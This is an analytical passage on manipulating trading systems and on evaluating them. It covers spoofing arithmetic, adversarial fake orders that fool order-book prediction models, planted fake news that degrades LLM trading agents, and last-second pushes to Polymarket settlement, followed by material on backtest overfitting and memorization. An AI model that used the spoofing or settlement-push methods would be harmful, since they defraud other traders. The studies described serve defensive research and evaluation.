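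## Deliberate manipulation of trading systems and prices

The rival who sells ahead of a fund's forced sale profits from that trade alone, but a manipulator's order usually loses money on its own. She places it to mislead other people or their models with false demand, a false price or false news, and she profits from how they react or from a bet she has made elsewhere.

The best-known kind of manipulation is spoofing, which means posting orders that one intends to cancel. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares when the highest buy order is at $49.99 and the lowest sell order is at $50.01. She posts orders to buy 5,000 shares at $49.97. A trading model treats them as real demand, predicts a rise and buys the 1,000 shares from her at $50.01, so she makes $20 more than if she had sold at $49.99. But other traders may sell her all 5,000 shares before she can cancel her buy orders. If the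 price then drops to $49.90, she loses $350. The scheme is profitable only if that happens less than about 5% of the time. Spoofing has also been illegal in the United States since 2010, so she risks prosecution.

### What limits a manipulator

A threat model for a market has to specify what the manipulator can afford, how much she can do before someone notices, and what she knows. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, built these limits into attacks on models that use order book data. They trained simple models on Nasdaq orders for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from autumn 2019. Each model took one minute of data as input and predicted whether a share's price would rise, fall or barely change over the next ten seconds. The attacker could add orders but couldn't alter anyone else's.

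Cost was a weak limit on the attacker. The average attack cost less than a dollar, because few orders fill within a minute and prices fall about as often as they rise. Goldblum and colleagues instead set a $100,000 cap on the capital the attacker would need if every order filled. To measure how conspicuous the attack was, they calculated what fraction of all shares in buy and sell orders came from the false orders.

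Not knowing the future limits the attacker more strictly. In the first version of the attack, she saw the whole minute in advance, knew the right answer and had a copy of the model. No real trader has these advantages. For the second version, the researchers prepared one sequence of orders that worked on many past minutes, then used it unchanged on later days, including against models they hadn't used to design it.

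One neural network predicted Ford's price correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding random orders that needed over $2 million in capital reduced its accuracy to 33.1%. Orders chosen with full knowledge of the network reduced it to 7.2%, although they needed only about $24,000 and made up 0.4% of the order book. A test that used only random noise would have missed nearly all of this weakness.

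The sequence prepared in advance did less damage but is a more realistic threat. When the same network would otherwise have correctly given a different answer, the sequence made it give the attacker's chosen answer 36% of the time. For a second type of network, the figure was 40%. That network had seemed the most robust under the first attack, probably because, like some of the image defences, it had disrupted the search for weaknesses without removing them.

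Both versions of the attack replay a recorded market, in which no other trader reacts to the false orders. Goldblum and colleagues also measured wrong predictions, not the attacker's profit, and a wrong prediction earns her nothing unless the victim trades on it at a price that suits her. An average cost near zero is a poor measure of the risk of a single bad fill, like the $350 loss above. The attacks hardly worked on Nvidia. Its shares then cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much as Ford's. An attacker can't add a fraction of a share, so she could alter Nvidia's order book only in coarse steps.

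### Who sets the market's conditions

Researchers who train market-making programs often give the adversary far more power than any trader has, by letting it control the market. In *Robust Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2023), a program learns to quote prices in a simulated market. The adversary sets three numbers that describe this market: the trend in the price, how often orders arrive, and how quickly orders become less frequent as the program's quotes move away from the current price. A fixed adversary sets the trend to zero and never changes any of the numbers. A random adversary draws new ones before each run. A strategic adversary has learned to pick them at every step to minimize the program's reward.

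The same researchers repeated the comparison in *ARL-Based Multi-Action Market Making with Hawkes Processes and Variable Volatility* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2024), with orders that arrive in bursts. The table gives results for programs that always quote and have no penalty for holding shares. The Sharpe ratio here is the average final profit divided by its standard deviation across runs, so it isn't comparable with an annual one.

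| Adversary in training | Profit, 2023 | Sharpe ratio, 2023 | Profit, 2024 | Sharpe ratio, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 66.8 | 5.9 | 2.19 | 0.67 |
| Random | 61.0 | 14.8 | 2.94 | 0.79 |
| Strategic | 57.7 | 16.5 | 3.86 | 1.04 |

In 2023, the program trained against the fixed adversary ranked first by profit but last by Sharpe ratio. In 2024, the program trained against the strategic adversary ranked first by both. Each study also tried six penalties for holding shares. With or without a penalty, training against the strategic adversary produced the highest Sharpe ratio and training against the fixed one produced the lowest, but the profit ranking varied with the penalty.

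The adversary may account for little of the improvement. In the 2023 study, a program trained in the fixed market with a very small penalty for holding shares earned 64.6 with a Sharpe ratio of 14.6. That is nearly all the profit of the first program in the table and most of the steadiness of the third. Presumably the unpenalized program let its holdings build up because the price had no trend during training, and either a penalty or an adversary that can create a trend discourages this.

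Every program in the table was also tested in the fixed market, so the results show how training against an adversary affects performance in calm conditions, not how any of the programs would perform under attack. The 2024 study tested some programs with volatility 100 times higher and reported almost the same average profit and variation in profit. This is hard to believe, because the gains and losses on even one share would vary about 100 times as much. The higher volatility setting may not have been applied during the test.

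In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025), an adversary that controlled volatility and the flow of orders had learned to hurt a simple market maker that followed a fixed rule. The researchers trained a program, Agent A, in the conditions this adversary created, then tested it alone and against two rivals. One rival had learned to maximize its own profit, and the other to minimize A's reward.

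| Test | A's profit | Rival's profit | A's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, fixed market | 506 | – | 1.75 |
| Alone, adversary sets conditions | 626 | – | 1.75 |
| Against the self-interested rival | 193 | 275 | 1.71 |
| Against the hostile rival | 81 | 261 | 1.64 |

The adversary, which had learned to harm a different market maker, raised A's profit by 24%. The conditions it chose seem to have brought A more orders. An attack designed for one model can evidently help another, so the second model's surviving it is poor evidence that the second model is robust.

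The hostile rival, which had trained against A, cut A's profit by 84%. But the self-interested rival, which was only competing for the same customers, caused about three quarters as much loss. The self-interested rival also earned less than A when each traded alone (437 against 506) but more when they traded together. A's Sharpe ratio fell by only 6% even against the hostile rival, so reporting only that ratio would have hidden most of the damage.

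The hostile rival took A's customers by offering them better prices and showed them nothing false, so it was not a manipulator. The average gap between buying and selling prices narrowed from 4.96 to 4.01.

### Robustness through inaction

An agent can also resist manipulation by ignoring the market. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models as financial agents. In its cryptocurrency test, the agents traded on four versions of historical prices: one that was clean, one with random noise, one that added misleading trends and false breakouts, and one with false signals aimed at common trading rules. The score, out of 100, combined returns, the Sharpe ratio, the share of winning trades and the avoidance of large losses.

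| | Clean | Noisy | Misleading trends | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, range | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

Seven models scored between 32 and about 34 on all four versions. Yuan and colleagues infer that these models either barely traded or bought and held, since false signals can't mislead an agent that doesn't act on signals. The inference is reasonable, though a count of each model's trades would have settled it.

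Gemma3-27B had the largest drop of any model, losing 28.5 points when the prices became noisy, so by that measure it was the least robust. Yet even its worst score, 34.2, was slightly above the best score among the seven steady models on the same noisy prices, and it beat them easily on the other three versions. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports the model's scores on clean data and under attack.

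Four of the five models that seemed to trade actively scored higher on the false signals than on clean prices, although the false signals were meant to be the hardest version. The researchers had fixed all four versions in advance, so the signals targeted popular trading rules whether or not a given model used them. An opponent who had watched Gemma3-27B trade would have chosen noise instead. As with fixed attacks on image classifiers, a good score shows only that these particular changes did little harm. Editing a file of old prices is also free, while moving a real price by 2%, the size of the noise, could be very expensive.

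The evidence is limited in any case. The cryptocurrency part had six tasks, each model ran once, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones. According to the paper's abstract, eight of 13 models varied by less than one point, but according to its introduction, seven of 12 varied by less than two. The abstract may also count a variant of one model that reasons at greater length. That would explain the higher counts but not the claim of less than one point, because one of the seven models varied by 1.7 points.

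In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) disturbed one component of a trading agent at a time while it traded about 100 large American stocks over one past month. Some attacks, such as altering the agent's record of its own holdings, require breaking into its computer, but planting fake news does not. An agent that chose its own tools returned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% when the researchers replaced some of the real news with invented crises and breakthroughs.

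News thus added 3.8 points when genuine and took away 2.5 points when partly fake. Taken at face value, these figures mean the agent should ignore the news only if it expects such an attack in more than about three months out of five. A test on one month of prices, with no trading costs, can't support a precise threshold, but a defence should be judged this way, by weighing its protection against the information it gives up.

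A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.8% with fake news, and its portfolio never fell more than 1% from a peak. On average it had only 27% of its money invested, so these results are weak evidence of robustness. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to the limits of its design and note that the fake news still influenced its decisions. They give no figures for this agent with real news, so readers can't tell how much the attack reduced its return.

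### Moving the outcome

A manipulator can also change the outcome that decides whether a forecast was right. Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a contract's price serves as a forecast. Economists have mostly thought these forecasts are hard to corrupt. In 2009 Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued that a manipulator could even make them more accurate, because her badly priced orders give informed traders more to gain. But although bettors usually can't change the result of an election, those who bet on the price of bitcoin can move that price by buying bitcoin.

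*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract that the prediction market Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026. The contract pays $1 if bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. An outside service supplies the official price by combining prices from many exchanges. The paper compares trading on Binance, the largest of these exchanges, before and after the launch.

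After the launch, net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where the contract was still priced near even, so that a small push could decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news would have moved the price permanently. On Polymarket's 15-minute contract, the increase was only about 7%, with no reversal. Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price in 15 minutes, so a small push decides the result less often.

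A manipulator can profit on Polymarket by moving the much larger bitcoin market on Binance, because she can resell the bitcoin afterwards and lose only the fees and the loss on resale. In a typical window, people trade about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. In windows with a large upward push, the suspected manipulators together held about 8,800 contracts that bitcoin would rise, and net purchases on Binance in the last ten seconds came to about $1.7 million. If such a push raised the chance of winning by a third, it would be worth about $2,900, and it would be profitable as long as buying and reselling the bitcoin cost less than 17 basis points.

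Dai and colleagues labelled a window as manipulated if its last-second order flow, relative to its usual flow, was in the top tenth, which gave them about 1,600 windows. A side with a 90–100% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when the last-second orders in a manipulated window went against it. That comparison overstates the case for manipulation, because large orders against the favourite would make it lose more often whatever their purpose. The reversals and the concentration in near-even windows are better evidence of intent.

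These pushes also distort any score based on the outcomes. A forecaster who gives the favourite a 95% chance has an expected squared error of 0.01 if the favourite loses 1% of the time and 0.31 if it loses 34% of the time. In the second case, a forecaster who always said 50% would do better, with 0.25. A model could improve its score in that case by learning to predict the pushes, without learning anything about the value of bitcoin.

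Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could add up each account's profits. They classed 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators because each had made at least $2,000 over at least five manipulated windows. Together these accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and market makers lost $0.6 million.

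The $8.2 million figure ranges from $4.1 million to $10.0 million under looser or stricter thresholds. Choosing accounts by their profits also guarantees that the group made money, and the group must include some people who were lucky or who spotted the pushes and followed them. The blockchain shows who held the contracts but not who placed the orders on Binance. Applying the same rule to 1,600 random windows would show how many accounts qualify by chance.

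In August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study's first version, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and the averaging window soon became the last 60 seconds. A push confined to the last ten seconds moves that average only a sixth as far as it moves the price itself. To shift the settlement by the same amount as before, the manipulator would have to move the price six times as far, which under the square-root rule takes an order 36 times as large.

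The surge in orders and the reversals then largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes against the favourite succeeded no more often than chance moves did in normal windows. Dai and colleagues report that 921 accounts they classed as manipulators over the 79 days before the change made $7.4 million in manipulated windows, and only $8,000 over an equal period afterwards. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers selected the accounts for their earlier profits. The change in order flow is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on which accounts they chose. They also looked for manipulators who had adapted by spreading their orders over the whole minute, and found no sign of them.

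## What a test of a trading system should measure

A backtest of the last-second bitcoin pushes on Polymarket, run on data up to July 2026, would have shown a strong record but given no sign that a new settlement rule was about to remove most of the profit.

### Stating the target

Investors want to know a trading system's expected net return at a stated size, over a stated period, given how others respond to it. As a formula,

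target = E[net return of π in market M], with M drawn from D(π, q, H),

where π is the trading policy, q is the amount of money it trades and H is the period. D is a distribution map, so M is the market with the policy trading in it. The target has the same form as performative risk, with money in place of prediction errors.

The policy is everything that turns information into orders, including what the managers do after a loss. That response determined how much of its August 2007 losses a fund recovered. Trade size can determine whether a forecast makes any money, because large orders move prices against the trader. The tester should also name a benchmark, because almost any portfolio of shares makes money in a rising market.

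A backtest covers only part of this target:

| Part of the target | What a backtest does with it |
|---|---|
| How well the signals predicted past prices | Estimates it, with sampling error |
| Commissions and spreads | Calculates them, if the data include quotes |
| Whether anyone accepts the policy's offers | Assumes it |
| The policy's own price impact | Leaves it out or adds it by formula |
| Reactions of rivals and manipulators | Holds them fixed |
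| Next year's market conditions | Assumes they resemble the past |

Assumptions about how orders are executed can change which trading system looks best. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) kept the trading agents, simulated prices and performance measure fixed, and changed only the rules for executing orders. The agents' ranking often changed when they had two assets to trade, but was more stable when they had more. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that the same strategy can also get materially different Sharpe ratios from different backtesting programs.

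### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

Sampling error in a backtest is much larger than it looks if the researcher tried many strategies and reports the best one. Over y years, the estimated annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 1/√y, so after one year about one in six such strategies will have an estimated ratio above 1.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of N independent worthless strategies should look:

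expected best ratio ≈ [(1 − γ) z(1 − 1/N) + γ z(1 − 1/(Ne))] / √y,

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area below it. With 10 strategies and one year of data, the expected best ratio is 1.57. With 1,000 strategies it is about 3.2 over one year and 1.45 over five. A researcher with five years of data can try only 45 strategies before the best worthless one should reach a ratio of 1, and trying 1,000 would take more than ten years of data to keep it down to 1.

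Holding out some years of data helps less with trading systems than with spam filters because, as Bailey and colleagues argue, researchers already know roughly what happened in those years. Anyone who designs a strategy today knows about the crash of March 2020 and may include a rule that would have avoided it.

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on certain days of each month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the other versions gave less than a 1% probability that this version's true ratio was below zero, although the prices contained no pattern.

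By their formula, the best of 8,800 independent strategies should have had a ratio of nearly 2. The actual best was 1.27, about what 100 independent strategies would produce, because many of the versions traded on nearly the same days. So even a researcher who has honestly counted every version has to judge what number of trials to use in the formula.

### Correcting for the search

The deflated Sharpe ratio, from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compares a strategy with the best result that luck should have produced, instead of with zero. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives the formula:

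DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − S × SR + (K − 1)SR²/4)].

SR is the strategy's daily Sharpe ratio over T days, SR₀ is the highest ratio expected among the worthless trials, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. S is the skewness of the returns, which measures how lopsided they are, and K is their kurtosis, which measures how often extreme days occur.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years, and its returns follow a bell curve. If it was the only strategy tried, the formula gives more than 99.999%. If it was the best of 1,000, the formula gives 89%, which is below the usual 95% standard. A researcher who discloses only 10 of the 1,000 trials can report 99.8% instead. If the returns include rare, heavy losses instead of following a bell curve, with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 20, the result for the best of 1,000 falls from 89%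 to 84%.

The hurdle is very high for a short test. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had 139 test days and a log of 545 trials, which put SR₀ at 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year. None of its strategies came close. Keeping such a log from the start is the only reliable way to count the trials correctly. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), the software records every distinct strategy the search evaluates, so the correction doesn't rely on the researcher's memory.

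The probability of backtest overfitting measures whether choosing the best past performer helps at all. Bailey and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Divide the return records of all the strategies into 16 blocks of time.
2. Use eight blocks to pick the best strategy and the other eight to test it. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each split, find the winner's rank among all the strategies in the test blocks.
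4. Report the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median.

For the rule that traded on random prices, the probability of overfitting was 55%, so the best version did no better than one picked at random. When the researchers added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best version's Sharpe ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

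A high probability that the past winner will rank below the median doesn't prove that the strategies are worthless, because this will often happen when they are all equally good. The probability can also be low when no strategy makes money, if the winner is reliably the best of a bad set. Bailey and colleagues warn against searching for strategies that minimize this probability, because by Goodhart's law it would then stop being a good measure.

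Neither correction can detect an error that affects every trial, such as wrong trading costs or the use of data that weren't yet available. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a share after a headline about strong company results and shorts it after one about weak results. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade. When it used publication times and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 6.7. The difference came from headlines published after the 4 p.m. close, which the first version treated as known at the close. This error would have inflated the result even if a researcher had tried only this rule and so had no search to correct for.

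Both corrections also take the recorded market as given. Even if a strategy was truly the best of 1,000 on past prices, its orders can still be too large, rivals can copy it, and conditions can change in ways the data never covered.

### Models that remember the test period

Language models add a problem that older trading programs didn't have. If a model's training text runs up to 2026, it includes accounts of what happened in 2022, so a backtest on 2022 may measure the model's recall instead of its ability to predict.

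Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (0 would be guessing and 1 a perfect ranking). It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common direction. For periods after its training data end, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero.

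Dated inputs don't stop a model from using prices it remembers from training. Wang's benchmark replaces company names with codes, removes dates and rescales prices, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, point out that the remaining clues may still identify the episode. A model's failure to recall a price when asked also doesn't prove that it has forgotten the price.

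A language model doesn't always profit from remembering the test period. Wang ran six language models as trading agents in 91 backtests covering 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. All six had training data that extended past 2022, yet no run had a statistically significant alpha in any period, even when the agents could see real names and dates. Average alpha was −2.3% a year. In the median run, exposure to the market and to common investing styles, such as buying growth companies, accounted for 78% of the result.

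This is good evidence that these agents had no large edge, but single runs were too noisy to rule out a small one. The standard error of a run's alpha was about 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of about 14% could have been distinguished from noise. Pairs of runs that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in 2026.

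### What the published studies report

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading with language models in November 2026. They checked each study's reporting against six threats to validity, which gave 108 assessments, 20 of them "not applicable". No study fully documented any of the first five:

| Threat | Studies assessed | Fully documented | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of information and trades | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
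| The model's memory | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Selection and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Different market conditions | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

(The review's text counts four studies, not six, that met the standard for market conditions.)

Two of the cases show how information from the test period can unintentionally influence the way a test is set up. FinMem, a trading agent with a layered memory, used the risk setting that had earned the highest return during the test. FinCon, a team of agents, traded only shares with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so its choice of shares depended partly on news published after trading began.

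The choice of assets can matter more than anything the agent does. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. Holding equal amounts of all of them through 2020 would have returned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 index fund, because the list leaves out companies that later shrank.

Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system of several cooperating agents, in which costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22 on five stocks over one year. With one year of data, the standard error is about 1, so neither ratio is distinguishable from zero. The drop is more informative than either ratio because both were calculated from the same trades in the same market. However, the published results don't contain enough detail to reconstruct the Sharpe ratio or all of the costs.

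The review assesses what the studies reported, not how biased their results were, and the reviewers chose the sample by hand. A larger audit, *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026), found similar problems in 75 papers with trading tests. Just over half deducted no costs, and the median test lasted 12 months. Twenty-three papers reported a number of trials, but 13 of them counted only repeats of one configuration with different random seeds.

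Zhang reports that 98% of papers whose tests might overlap with the model's training data did nothing to control for it. That figure is high partly by definition, because the group excludes papers known to have tested after the training cutoff. A fairer figure is that 21 of the 75 papers used some control for memory. Zhang used language models to classify the papers and sells research software in this area, but has published the quotations behind each classification so that others can check them.

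### Tests that remove hindsight

Several other tests remove some of a backtest's assumptions:

| Test | Could the model remember the outcome? | Are the trades real? | Can others react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest after the training cutoff | No, if the stated cutoff is right | No | No |
| Live paper trading | No | No | No |
| Live trading with money | No | Yes | Yes, at the size traded |
| Live trading with randomized order sizes | No | Yes | Yes, and it isolates the effect of size |
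| Simulator with reacting participants | Possibly | No | Only as the designer assumed |

Testing after the cutoff takes few resources and is repeatable, but the period is short and each new model shortens it. Xu and colleagues also warn against assuming that performance falls at the cutoff because the model can no longer rely on memorized data, since market conditions may have changed at the same time.

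In live paper trading, a system makes its decisions in real time but places no orders. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) ran such a test on the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large American companies. Every night from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked a leading AI model to search the web and rate each company's shares. They then simulated buying the 20 highest-rated stocks at the next morning's opening price and holding them for a day.

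The portfolio gained about 50%, against 26% for the index. The study's text gives an alpha of 18.4 basis points a day and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, while its tables give 33.4 and 3.23, possibly because the researchers updated only the tables. The model failed to separate bad shares from average ones, as the returns on its lowest-rated shares were not significantly below what their risk would explain.

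The result is promising but imprecise. The main analysis covers 158 trading days, so the 95% interval around a Sharpe ratio of 2.43 runs from about zero to 4.9. Chen and Pu also switched to the newest version of the model whenever one appeared, so they tested a policy of always using the latest version. Nobody can repeat the test with the models and websites of 2025.

Chen and Pu's alpha of about 46% a year doesn't contradict Wang's result. Wang's agents were mostly smaller models that traded weekly among 56 companies and couldn't search the web. An alpha that large would have been obvious in Wang's runs, so the two systems evidently differ.

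Neither study placed an order. Chen and Pu argue that their strategy is practical because the gap between buying and selling prices was only about 2 basis points, but that gap applies only to small orders. Their portfolio replaced 57% of its shares on an average day. Suppose it held 20 equal positions in companies with the index's median trading volume, $365 million a day, and daily volatility of 3%. Price impact would then cancel the strategy's entire daily gain of 18.4 basis points at a portfolio size of about $21 million, by a rough calculation from the square-root rule with c = 1. The limit could be several times higher, because the model seems to have selected easily traded shares more often and c may be well below 1. Still, the claim that the strategy earns 18.4 basis points a day is incomplete without a portfolio size.

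Public live benchmarks have shorter records. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days, and DeepFund's main test covered March and April 2025. Agent Market Arena tested two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. According to Xu and colleagues, LiveTradeBench leaves out fees and spreads, and DeepFund leaves out transaction fees. After 50 days, the 95% margin of error on an annualized Sharpe ratio is about ±4.4, so readers can use these leaderboards to spot a disastrous system but not to rank decent ones reliably.

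Running a test for longer only partly helps. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that it takes 43 years of data to be 99.9% confident that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is better than noise. Few patterns would survive that long once rivals had found them.

### Trading with real money

When a system trades live with money, its trades are actual rather than assumed, and other traders can react to them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes one of the largest examples. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents built on the same language model traded their users' ether, a cryptocurrency, for 12 joke tokens known as memecoins.

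The number of agents makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They all traded the same tokens over the same three weeks, so a lucky or unlucky market would have affected them together. The study therefore treats each day as a single cluster when it calculates uncertainty. The agents probably also moved prices against each other because the market was so small. The results include that effect, but don't show what one agent would have earned alone, or what 10,000 would have done to the market.

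A fund can measure how much its own orders move the price by randomizing their size. It can't isolate this effect from ordinary trading records, because it tends to place its largest orders when it is most confident that the price is about to move anyway. If the computer instead picks each order's size at random, the large and small orders will have equally good forecasts on average, and any systematic difference in the price paid is due to size.

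In the earlier price-impact example, a $250,000 order moved the price by 10 basis points and a $1 million order by 20. If the fund compared the two sizes by each trade's profit after a day, the noise per trade would be about 200 basis points, the stock's daily volatility. The fund would need about 6,300 orders of each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The fund could instead compare the price it paid with the price when the order began. If each order takes ten minutes to complete, the noise is only about 32 basis points, so about 160 orders of each size would be enough.

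The fund can also skip some trades at random to see how much of a predicted rise would have happened without them. Neither experiment measures how rivals respond to the strategy as a whole, because a rival who has noticed the fund's pattern will trade against the small orders too.

### Simulated markets that react

A simulator can include such rivals. ABIDES, which David Byrd and colleagues introduced in 2019, runs an artificial exchange where many programmed agents trade through an order book. If the tested policy places a large order, the agents may respond to the change in the book. Microsoft's MarS generates the other traders' orders with a model trained on real orders, and the generated orders depend on what the tested policy has done.

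In a simulated market, other traders can respond to the agent, whereas a file of altered prices such as TraderBench's stays the same whatever the agent does. A tester can also compare policies fairly by running each one in its own copy of the market, so that the other traders respond to that policy and not to its competitor. Policy regret requires this comparison, which a live test can't provide.

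Simulated traders' reactions are only as realistic as the designer's assumptions. A simulator can calculate how far a shared edge shrinks with any number of rivals, but it provides no evidence of how many rivals exist. A model trained on recorded orders has a similar limitation, because those records include few examples of how traders respond to a policy nobody has used yet.

Xu and colleagues recommend calibrating simulated price impact against real trades of a similar size. A tester could get this evidence by placing randomized orders. If large orders move the price 10 basis points more than small ones in the real market but only 3 in the simulator, the tester should distrust the simulator's profits at any larger size. Even if the simulator matched real impact, its rivals might not learn or copy at a realistic speed.

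### If every deployment changes the market

A sceptic could argue that a trading system has no fixed performance to measure, because using it changes the market and other traders adapt, so the test result is out of date before anyone can act on it. This is a strong argument against claims like "this strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 2" when they are made without specifying a size, period or audience.

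A target that includes the market's response to a fund's trades can still have a definite value. A fund can correctly predict what it will earn after its trades move the price, just as a published forecast can come true after people react to it. In practice, some responses are larger, slower or better informed than any that occurred in the test. A fund can deal with this by limiting its claim. For instance, it could claim that orders of up to $1 million, in shares that trade at least $100 million a day, will earn at least 10 basis points after costs over the next three months, provided that its trading rules stay secret.

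Each limit in the claim rules out a response that the test can't measure. The cap on size means the fund doesn't have to extrapolate price impact to orders larger than any it has tried. The three-month horizon gives rivals less time to discover and copy the pattern. Secrecy matters because McLean and Pontiff's results suggest that publishing a pattern attracts new competitors.

The claim is also testable in the time available. If the noise in each trade is 200 basis points, a test needs about 3,100 independent trades to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true net return of 10 basis points from zero. A fund that makes 50 trades a day would finish in about three months. Returns on trades made the same day are usually correlated, so a real test would take longer unless the fund hedged against general market moves. If the fund names a single policy before the test starts, the result needs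 no correction for searching over many policies.

Secrecy is the hardest condition to guarantee, because a fund's orders reveal something about its rules even if no employee talks. A patient rival could also study the fund throughout the test and act only when the fund starts trading larger amounts. No three-month test can exclude this, just as no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. The fund can limit the damage by increasing its size in steps and testing again at each one. Under the square-root rule, raising orders from $1 million to $4 million should double their impact. If the impact rises by much more than that, somebody may have started trading against the fund.
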